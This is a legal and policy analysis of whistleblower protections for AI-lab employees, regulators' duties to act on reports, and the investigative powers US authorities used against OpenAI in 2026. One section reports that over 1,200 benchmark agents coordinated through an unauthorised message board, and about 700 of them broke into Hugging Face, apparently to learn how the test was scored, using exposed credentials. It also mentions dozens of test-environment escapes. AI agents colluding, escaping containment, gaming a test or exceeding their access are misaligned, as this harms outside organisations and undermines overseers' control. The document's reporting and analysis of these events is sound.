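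The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would add reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. The employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues welcome the bill but want it to mention equity explicitly, because courts disagree about unvested shares. They are right to ask for this, since double back pay would have meant little to Kokotajlo, whose loss would have been in shares. They also propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue and a presumption that anything the employer does within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

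Confidentiality agreements cannot override any of these rights. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure or a report under the general law. The Directive and the federal bill also bar waivers, and the bill bars agreements that force employees into private arbitration. But each protects only the disclosures it lists, so a developer can still enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement against someone who tells a journalist or a friend at another laboratory.

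Trade-secret law complicates these protections. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, a condition LawAI highlights. SB 53 protects a covered employee from dismissal for giving the Attorney General secret test results about a danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity may not cover that disclosure. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts should help, though no court has yet ruled on how the two statutes interact.

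### The federal bill's progress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect reports made inside the company or to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would apply in every state and sets no minimum level of deaths or damage.

The bill covers a danger only where there was a "failure to appropriately respond" to it, and this condition could weaken the protection. Gitau and colleagues argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also object that the only legal violations the bill covers are those of federal law. Someone who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would also have to show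 that it involved a danger or a security lapse.

The Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction over the bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026), and there appears to have been no vote on it since. If Congress does not pass it by the end of the session in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to start again under the new Democratic majorities described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

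### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers agree on some of the sequence of events but disagree about why the three were fired.

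The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Over the summer, the researchers had argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version with Greenblatt, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

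Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had let METR examine the Hugging Face attack and assigned Korbak to work with METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

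The researchers say the company gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

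Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake, shared it with nobody and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". She also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings.

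On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being The Information's source and said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

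OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said investigators had uncovered a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not describe that breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the researchers about keeping models open to monitoring.

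OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024 after an internal investigation, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Neither the 2024 firings nor the researchers' record of raising concerns shows why the company made the 2026 dismissals. The evidence that might, including the phone records and OpenAI's investigation file, is not public.

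If the three sued under SB 53, their internal warnings would probably matter more than their outside contacts. They would have to show that they were covered employees, that they had warned someone with authority about a danger serious enough for the statute to cover, and that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That would be hard to do without describing the breach of trust it has so far kept private.

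### Telling a private safety group

In California, neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law would protect an employee who, without the company's permission, gave METR, Redwood or a campaign group confidential information about a suspected danger. SB 53 covers disclosures to officials and people inside the company. The general law covers disclosures to government agencies, public bodies conducting an inquiry, and people inside the company. A developer's contract with METR does not make METR a public authority. If the company authorised the conversation, the employee may have a good defence that they broke no policy, but that defence rests on the employer's instructions, not on a whistleblower's right.

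General law in New York and Illinois has much the same effect, since it mainly protects reports to public bodies and people with authority in the workplace. The federal bill would not change this. It has no clause like the one Gitau and colleagues propose, which would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

The EU Directive protects an insider who goes public if an authority has failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authority carries a risk of retaliation or has little prospect of success. A confidential message to one outside researcher is neither a report to an authority nor, on the ordinary meaning of the words, a public disclosure. An employee in Paris who privately asked an expert for a second opinion would therefore not be protected, even though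 one who published a warning might be.

American trade-secret law is slightly more permissive about reporting through an intermediary. Its immunity covers disclosures made to an official "either directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that a safety group was only carrying a sealed report to the Attorney General. That argument would be risky if anyone at the group read the report. A lawyer is a much safer intermediary because the statute explicitly covers disclosures to attorneys, though only to report suspected violations of law.

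There is a serious case for wider protection, because private groups have expertise that a state office may lack. METR's investigation, for example, did much to reveal the scale of the July attack. An employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming may need that expertise before going to an official. But LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. It also warns that publishing dangerous capabilities could help people reproduce them. Secret model designs, which were at issue in the OpenAI dismissals, raise the same worry.

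Lawmakers could partly address both concerns by protecting disclosures only to evaluators that an authority has approved and that have agreed to keep secrets. Korbak has made a more modest request, asking companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Written rules would not protect an employee whom the company had forbidden to speak, but they would make it harder to dispute later what the company had allowed.

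## When must an authority act on a report?

California's law can protect an insider who writes to the right office even if no one there has to investigate. By contrast, around 1970 Congress gave employees in mines and other workplaces a way to compel an inspection.

An authority must act on a report if the law prescribes the next step, which may be an inspection, a decision or just a written explanation. Otherwise, an official chooses what to do with the report. Under many laws, an official first assesses the report and must take the prescribed step only if the assessment favours the complainant.

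### Workplaces and mines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the US federal regulator for workplace safety. Section 8(f) of its governing statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*, lets employees or their representative request an inspection if they believe a breach of a safety standard threatens physical harm or there is an imminent danger. They must submit a signed, written complaint that gives the grounds "with reasonable particularity". The employer receives a copy by the time inspectors arrive, but OSHA leaves out the employees' names if the complainant asks.

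If OSHA then finds reasonable grounds to believe the complaint, it must make a special inspection as soon as practicable. If it finds none, it must tell the employees so in writing, but the statute doesn't require it to explain why. Congress required written reasons only later, when employees seek review of an inspector's decision not to issue a citation for a violation they alleged.

Under the regulation reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Complaints by employees*, inspectors are also not limited to the matters in a complaint, so they can find problems that the complainant never saw. If a similar rule applied to a frontier developer, an employee's report of a missing risk assessment could lead inspectors to examine the test environment as well.

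Miners have a stronger right under section 103(g) of the Mine Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*. A miners' representative with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger has "a right to obtain an immediate inspection", as does an individual miner where there is no representative. The complainant must give written, signed notice, but the mine operator's copy omits the complainant's name even if the complainant hasn't asked for secrecy.

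OSHA decides whether a complaint is plausible before it sends an inspector. The Mine Act instead requires an inspection as soon as possible after the notice arrives, and the government decides afterwards whether the violation or danger exists. Officials could presumably still reject a notice that alleged no violation or danger, but they have much less room than OSHA to dismiss a complaint without an inspection.

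In mining, complaints only supplement routine inspections. The government must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. A miner who complains is therefore asking an inspector who already knows the site to come back sooner. No American authority makes comparable routine visits to frontier developers, so an inspector answering a first complaint would have to learn how the company works while investigating it.

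### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, accepts petitions from anyone, including people who neither work at the plant nor live near it. Under a 1974 rule, 10 CFR 2.206, they may ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take any other proper action. The petition must name the action sought and the facts behind it, according to the eCFR's *Requests for action under this subpart*.

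The responsible director must then, within a reasonable time, either start the requested proceeding or refuse in writing with reasons. The rule does not require the director to inspect. The NRC does not accept unsupported claims or general opposition to nuclear power as sufficient grounds. It treats a petition that fails its criteria as ordinary correspondence, which it still answers. Once it accepts a petition, it keeps the petitioner informed and publishes notices of the petition and the decision, along with periodic status reports.

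Under the NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), officials can grant a request in whole or in part, take a different action that addresses the petitioner's concern, or deny the request. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* sets a goal of issuing a proposed decision on an uncomplicated petition in under 120 days and a final decision 45 days after the comment period. That would be slow for a dangerous model already in use, but reasonable for a dispute over whether a company followed its safety framework.

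The Midas Project complained that risk tiers were missing. Under a rule like the NRC's, it could have petitioned for an official to question OpenAI about them, and would have been entitled to a reasoned answer.

### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union's scientific panel, a group of independent AI experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a formal warning called a qualified alert. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add other relevant information, including information it has gathered itself.

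Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission, so at least 31 must agree. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so an outsider with good evidence could try to interest one of them. But the outsider cannot file an alert or force a vote.

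The panel may struggle to get its own evidence. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a provider, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. If the Office agrees, only that member and the two contributors the regulation provides for can see the documents. Most members could therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the documents that prompted it.

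After a complete alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for documents but not for closing an alert, though general EU rules on giving reasons might still apply.

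The Act is somewhat inconsistent about the effect of an alert. *Recital 163*, on the European Commission's site, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it doesn't normally create a duty that the article leaves out. The AI Office must make a decision about an alert, but it can decide to take no action.

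| Route | Who can use it | What the authority must do | What it owes the complainant if it declines or finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, section 103(g) | Miners' representative, or a miner where there is none | Inspect as soon as possible | Written notice that it found no violation or danger |
| Workplace safety, section 8(f) | Employees or their representative | Inspect if it finds reasonable grounds | Written notice of refusal |
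| Nuclear petition, 10 CFR 2.206 | Any person | Start the proceeding or refuse | Written reasons |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Decide within two weeks whether to act | Nothing specified |
| California's incident portal | Anyone | Nothing | Nothing |

In the American laws, the authority's duty to act generally gets weaker as more people are allowed to complain. That is sensible, because miners know the mine and have to work in it, while anyone in the country can petition the NRC. The EU's alert is an exception, because more than 30 appointed experts must agree to send one and they still cannot oblige the authority to investigate. The EU's tool for general complaints is not an alternative, because it excludes the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

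Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. But *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) dates the panel's appointment to 1 June 2026, when most of that year had passed.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none. It reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, covering every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU and the changes the companies had made since. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also doesn't attribute the first formal requests,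 on 29 August, to an alert. Alerts aren't on the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the panel could conceivably have issued one privately.

The panel may not have needed an alert, since the AI Office was already asking questions and was willing to include the panel's. An alert would matter more if the Office were reluctant to act, but that is also when the Office's freedom to close the alert would matter most.

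### What a rejected complainant can do

If an agency declines to act on a report, the complainant can sometimes appeal to a more senior official. OSHA's regulations (29 CFR 1903.12) let an employee who is refused an inspection send a written statement to a regional official. The official may hold an informal conference and must give reasons for the decision, which is final within the agency. At the NRC, the commissioners have 25 days to review a director's refusal on their own initiative, but they will not consider requests for review.

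American courts usually won't force an agency to act on a report. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that such a decision involves technical judgment and the use of limited resources, and that an agency generally doesn't coerce anyone by declining to act.

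Congress can overcome the presumption against judicial review by giving an agency guidelines for deciding whether to enforce. If a miner gave valid notice and no inspector came, the miner would probably have a decent argument, because the Mine Act requires an inspection. An employee turned away by OSHA would have a harder time, because OSHA must inspect only if it decides there are reasonable grounds for the complaint. Petitioners to the NRC have done badly in court. In *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), a federal appeals court declined to review the NRC's refusal of a petition about security at the Indian Point nuclear plant. The NRC must give reasons for a refusal, but courts generally will not decide whether those reasons are sound.

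*Heckler* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't settle what a California court would do. State courts can order officials to perform a clear legal duty, but someone whose tip to the Office of Emergency Services went unread would have difficulty showing that the Office had a duty to read it, because the Office "may" review reports from the public but doesn't have to.

An EU resident who thinks the Commission mishandled a complaint can ask the European Ombudsman to investigate. The Ombudsman can criticise a delay or a missing explanation and recommend a remedy, but cannot order the Commission to inspect a developer. Going to the EU's courts is harder, because a complainant generally has to show that the Commission took a decision affecting their own legal position, or failed to take one it owed them. A citizen worried about a model's general dangers would struggle to show either. The implementing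 regulation gives the scientific panel no right to appeal when an alert is closed.

### What screening does to 1,000 reports

Whether an authority should have a duty to act on reports or discretion over them depends partly on how many reports are true and how accurately officials can screen them. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports about frontier developers, of which 20 are true. Officials screen them on paper, passing 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones.

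They pass 18 true reports and 49 false ones, so about three in four of the authority's 67 inspections find nothing. The screen is quite good, but false reports outnumber true ones by 49 to 1 before screening, so even a small error rate lets many through. The authority also misses two real violations.

If the law required an inspection after every report, the authority would catch all 20 violations, but it would need 1,000 inspections. The extra 933 would find just two more violations, or one for about every 467 inspections. That might be justified if each missed violation could lead to a catastrophe and inspections were cheap, but an authority with a few dozen specialists could not carry out that many.

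The share of inspections that are justified depends heavily on how many of the reports are true. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were true, the same screen would lead to 220 inspections, 180 of them justified. Employees' reports are probably true more often than the general public's, which is a good reason to give an authority less discretion over whether to act on them.

The case for requiring an inspection after every report is stronger when the regulator is captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it supervises, and screens reports badly. If officials passed only half of the true reports, and still 5% of the false ones, they would miss ten violations. Inspecting every rejected report would then take about 94 inspections for each extra violation found. Even if the authority would otherwise do nothing, inspecting after every report would take 50 inspections per violation. Improving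 the screening would usually take fewer resources than abolishing it.

A second, less intrusive check would help more. Suppose the authority demanded documents in all 67 cases, and this check was as accurate as the first, with errors independent of the first check's. The authority would then make about 19 inspections, roughly 16 of them justified. It would miss about four violations in all, and most companies facing false reports would not be inspected.

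### Duty or discretion

Europe's response to this year's incidents gives some support to the case for binding deadlines. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the delay is excusable because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August.

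A statutory duty to inspect doesn't guarantee enough inspectors, however, and an agency's response can fall far behind demand. In a 2021 report on the pandemic, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General found that OSHA had received 15% more complaints in 2020 than in a similar period of 2019 but carried out 50% fewer inspections. Section 8(f) was in force throughout, although conditions were exceptional.

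Complaints can also draw inspectors away from sites where nobody has complained. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen for random inspection with similar ones that were not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. The study didn't test whether complaint-led inspections find more violations. Simply comparing violation rates would be misleading, since complaints tend to concern workplaces where something already looks wrong. But the study suggests that an authority would lose the safety benefit of random inspections if complaints took up all its inspectors' time.

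Discretion also protects against abuse. If every report forced an inspection, a rival could tie up a developer's security team by sending a few letters. Allowing only employees to force inspections discourages this, though a company could still persuade a competitor's employee to file a report.

Security is a better argument for letting an authority decide whether to inspect an AI developer than a factory, because a careless or dishonest inspector could expose model weights. If each visit carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious leak (an invented figure), 67 visits would carry about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and a thousand visits about 63%. Written questions avoid most of this risk, and testing a model remotely may too. A duty to respond to credible reports can therefore be much stricter than a duty to enter the building.

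When a complaint doesn't meet the formal requirements, OSHA often contacts the employer, asks for a reply within five working days and considers an inspection if the answer is inadequate. An AI authority could do much the same with a binding information request, but it would still need some ability to check the company's answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a group of organisations has asked the EU to build that ability because the most demanding duties on developers rest on the companies' own declarations.

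For employees' reports, OSHA's rule looks like the best starting point, as long as the authority must also give reasons when it finds no reasonable grounds. A captured official could still refuse to act, but would have to sign an explanation that a superior, a legislator or a journalist might later read. For reports from the general public, an authority could probably manage no more than a reasoned answer on the NRC's model.

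Some events justify an inspection even if no one complains. The Mine Act requires at least one spot inspection every five working days in mines that release more than a million cubic feet of methane a day. The AI equivalent might be an agent's escape from a test environment. But if Bonta's account is right, OpenAI alone has admitted more than 80 such escapes, so lawmakers would need a threshold, perhaps counting only escapes in which the agent reached another organisation's systems.

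## What can American authorities compel today?

American authorities can force a frontier developer to hand over documents, answer questions in writing and send people to testify. But no federal or state agency has an inspection power written specifically for frontier AI, like the one mine inspectors have for mines. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any American authority using compulsion to enter a frontier developer's premises or examine a model.

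The powers that do exist are mostly general powers over business, and officials used several of them after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. According to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026), the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the purpose was apparently more to learn how the test's scoring system worked than to steal the answers. The models also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services.

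Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had reached its internal datasets and credentials. Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. By then the FBI knew about the attack, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

### What a state attorney general can demand

A state attorney general can usually subpoena a company before suing it. In California, this power comes from Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow, which let the head of a state department demand documents and testimony on matters within its jurisdiction. If the company refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena.

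The subpoena must be relevant to a lawful inquiry and reasonably specific, but the Attorney General doesn't need to show that a violation probably occurred. A press report or a credible tip can therefore be enough to start. According to AI Directory, citing a Wall Street Journal report, New York's Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena in June, before the attack, on behalf of a coalition of states. It asked about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, among other subjects.

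A subpoena can compel a company to produce existing records and people to testify about what they know. It would cover an agent's logs, for example, or an engineer's warning about them. It doesn't normally require a company to run a new experiment or to let investigators question a model themselves or enter the company's premises.

SB 53 gives California's Attorney General more to investigate but no new investigative powers. He must sue and win before a court can impose a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. How a court would count violations is unsettled. If it agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI had wrongly left risk tiers out of three releases, it would have to decide whether to count one violation per release or one per missing tier.

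Consumer law is older and broader. California's unfair-competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state's attorney general can use it to enforce other statutes, and can ask a court to order a company to change its conduct. Most states have similar laws.

But these laws mainly concern what a business does to its customers. Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer, and OpenAI said the activity came mostly from an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. An investigator can try to overcome this limit by showing that the company misled the public about its safety. California has also sued for public nuisance, a claim that does not require a purchase.

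### The states' responses to the attack

The first joint response came on 4 August, when state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Iowa's Brenna Bird led the coalition, which had 15 states according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

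They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including those on the pre-release model and on how the company discovered the incident, City & State PA (2026) reported. They also told it to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could run them safely, and to make sure no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Such a letter is not binding in itself, but it makes deleting anything much riskier for a company, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it knew an authority might need.

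Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further by issuing a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026) announced the subpoena on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on section 8-19-9 of the state's code and contains 16 requests, which OpenAI had until 14 September to answer.

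The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that the state had asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit. The answer would give investigators an excellent list of witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics only weeks after Alabama had joined a letter asking the company to protect such people. Inviting staff to come forward confidentially would have been safer for them, though it would probably have produced fewer names.

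Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), thought Alabama was likely to share OpenAI's answers with other states while it considered whether those answers supported a legal claim. A small office could then benefit from a larger one's work, and one subpoena could inform several lawsuits.

California opened its formal investigation in early September and announced its subpoena of OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office named no statute as the basis for the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Less than seven weeks later, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing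 it of withholding much of what he had asked for.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT on 1 June, before the attack. Prosecutors had by then reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of the 2025 shootings at Florida State University. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing the attack and later incidents. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the orders he wants include bans on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and on developing any new model without independent third-party guardrails and approval.

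The request for outside approval is the most intrusive demand any state has made, since an approver could hardly do the job without examining the models. Uthmeier relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that because the Act expressly allows injunctions, the state need only show that it is substantially likely to win, without separately proving irreparable harm.

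Even if he is right about the test, the court may be reluctant to use a state consumer statute to control research in California. OpenAI can also point out that it paused training of its most capable models three days before he filed. He would presumably answer that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

More states have since gone to court. In mid-October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

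### California's memorandum with OpenAI

Bonta also has influence over OpenAI through a memorandum of understanding the company signed with him in October 2025, which set the conditions on which he would not object to its restructuring. The agreement left OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new for-profit company.

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, describes the memorandum's duties as mostly about governance. The Foundation had to appoint another director who does not sit on the for-profit's board, and did so in September 2026. The Foundation must also give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, calls the agreement binding and says the committee reviews the safety and security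 of each model.

Neither account mentions a right for the Attorney General to test a model, enter a building or see the committee's files, so it is unclear whether the memorandum entitles him to any information he could not already demand. He used an ordinary subpoena and then complained about the answers, which suggests that any such right is weak.

The memorandum could still help California's attorney general indirectly, by giving him a specific promise to investigate if he suspected that the committee had too few staff to review models properly. He also supervises charities, and section 12588 of California's Government Code lets him summon people to give information under oath and produce papers to check whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. He could use this power to question the Foundation's directors about their oversight of safety, but he has no equivalent power over a developer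 that no charity controls.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also examines banks and insurers, but its power to do so comes from banking and insurance law and would not automatically extend to AI developers.

METR describes RAISE as quite similar to SB 53, though RAISE demands more detailed frameworks. SB 53 gives no inspection power, and there is no clear sign that New York has added one. However, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the state's Attorney General issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business, which from January could include repeated breaches of RAISE.

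From 2027, Illinois will also require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without one or submitting false information is $1,000 a day. From 2028, the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General will receive a redacted copy of each developer's annual audit and, according to METR's summary, may request further access. The fine is negligible for a company of this size, but the audit will give officials an outsider's account of the developer's conduct to compare with the developer's own.

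### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In consumer protection investigations, it uses civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, a demand can require documents, physical items, written answers or reports, and testimony under oath. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

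Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about their investments and partnerships. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) calls these "compulsory orders". The daily penalty for failing to file a report is only several hundred dollars, so here too the FTC would need a court to compel a company determined not to comply.

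The FTC does not appear to have used section 6(b) for the recent safety incidents. It could use that power to ask every frontier developer the same questions about agents escaping from tests. The answers would show whether OpenAI's record is unusually bad or just better known, and would partly address the company's complaint that California has singled it out.

For now the FTC has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating them and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting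 White House Policy*. The interest in marketing makes sense because the FTC may find it easier to prove that a company made a false promise about safety than that an escaped agent injured consumers.

The FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives, an unnamed source told Axios. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the agency could compel the companies to testify before Congress, but that appears to be a mistake, because the FTC takes testimony for its own investigations and Congress summons its own witnesses.

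The FTC's powers are weakest at the end of a case, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order that governs the company's future conduct and carries penalties if broken. Some of these orders require regular outside assessments for many years, so a settlement could subject a developer to continuing checks that no AI statute now provides. The FTC seems unlikely to seek one, because President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and the FTC's chairman sits on his AI task force.

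### Congress

Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject it could legislate on, including AI safety. A witness who refuses to comply can be prosecuted for contempt, a misdemeanour, but in practice the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. Either chamber can also seek a court order to enforce the subpoena, which may take months or years.

Congressional committees can question executives in public about conduct that no existing law forbids. They cannot fine a developer or order it to change a safeguard, and they have no inspectors. They also decide for themselves whether to keep a company's trade secrets confidential. A developer may therefore worry more about giving a sensitive document to a committee than to the FTC, which has a legal duty to protect it.

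So far, members of Congress have mostly sent requests. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), House members asked OpenAI for its internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August, and the company provided only some of them, a week late. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for the delay.

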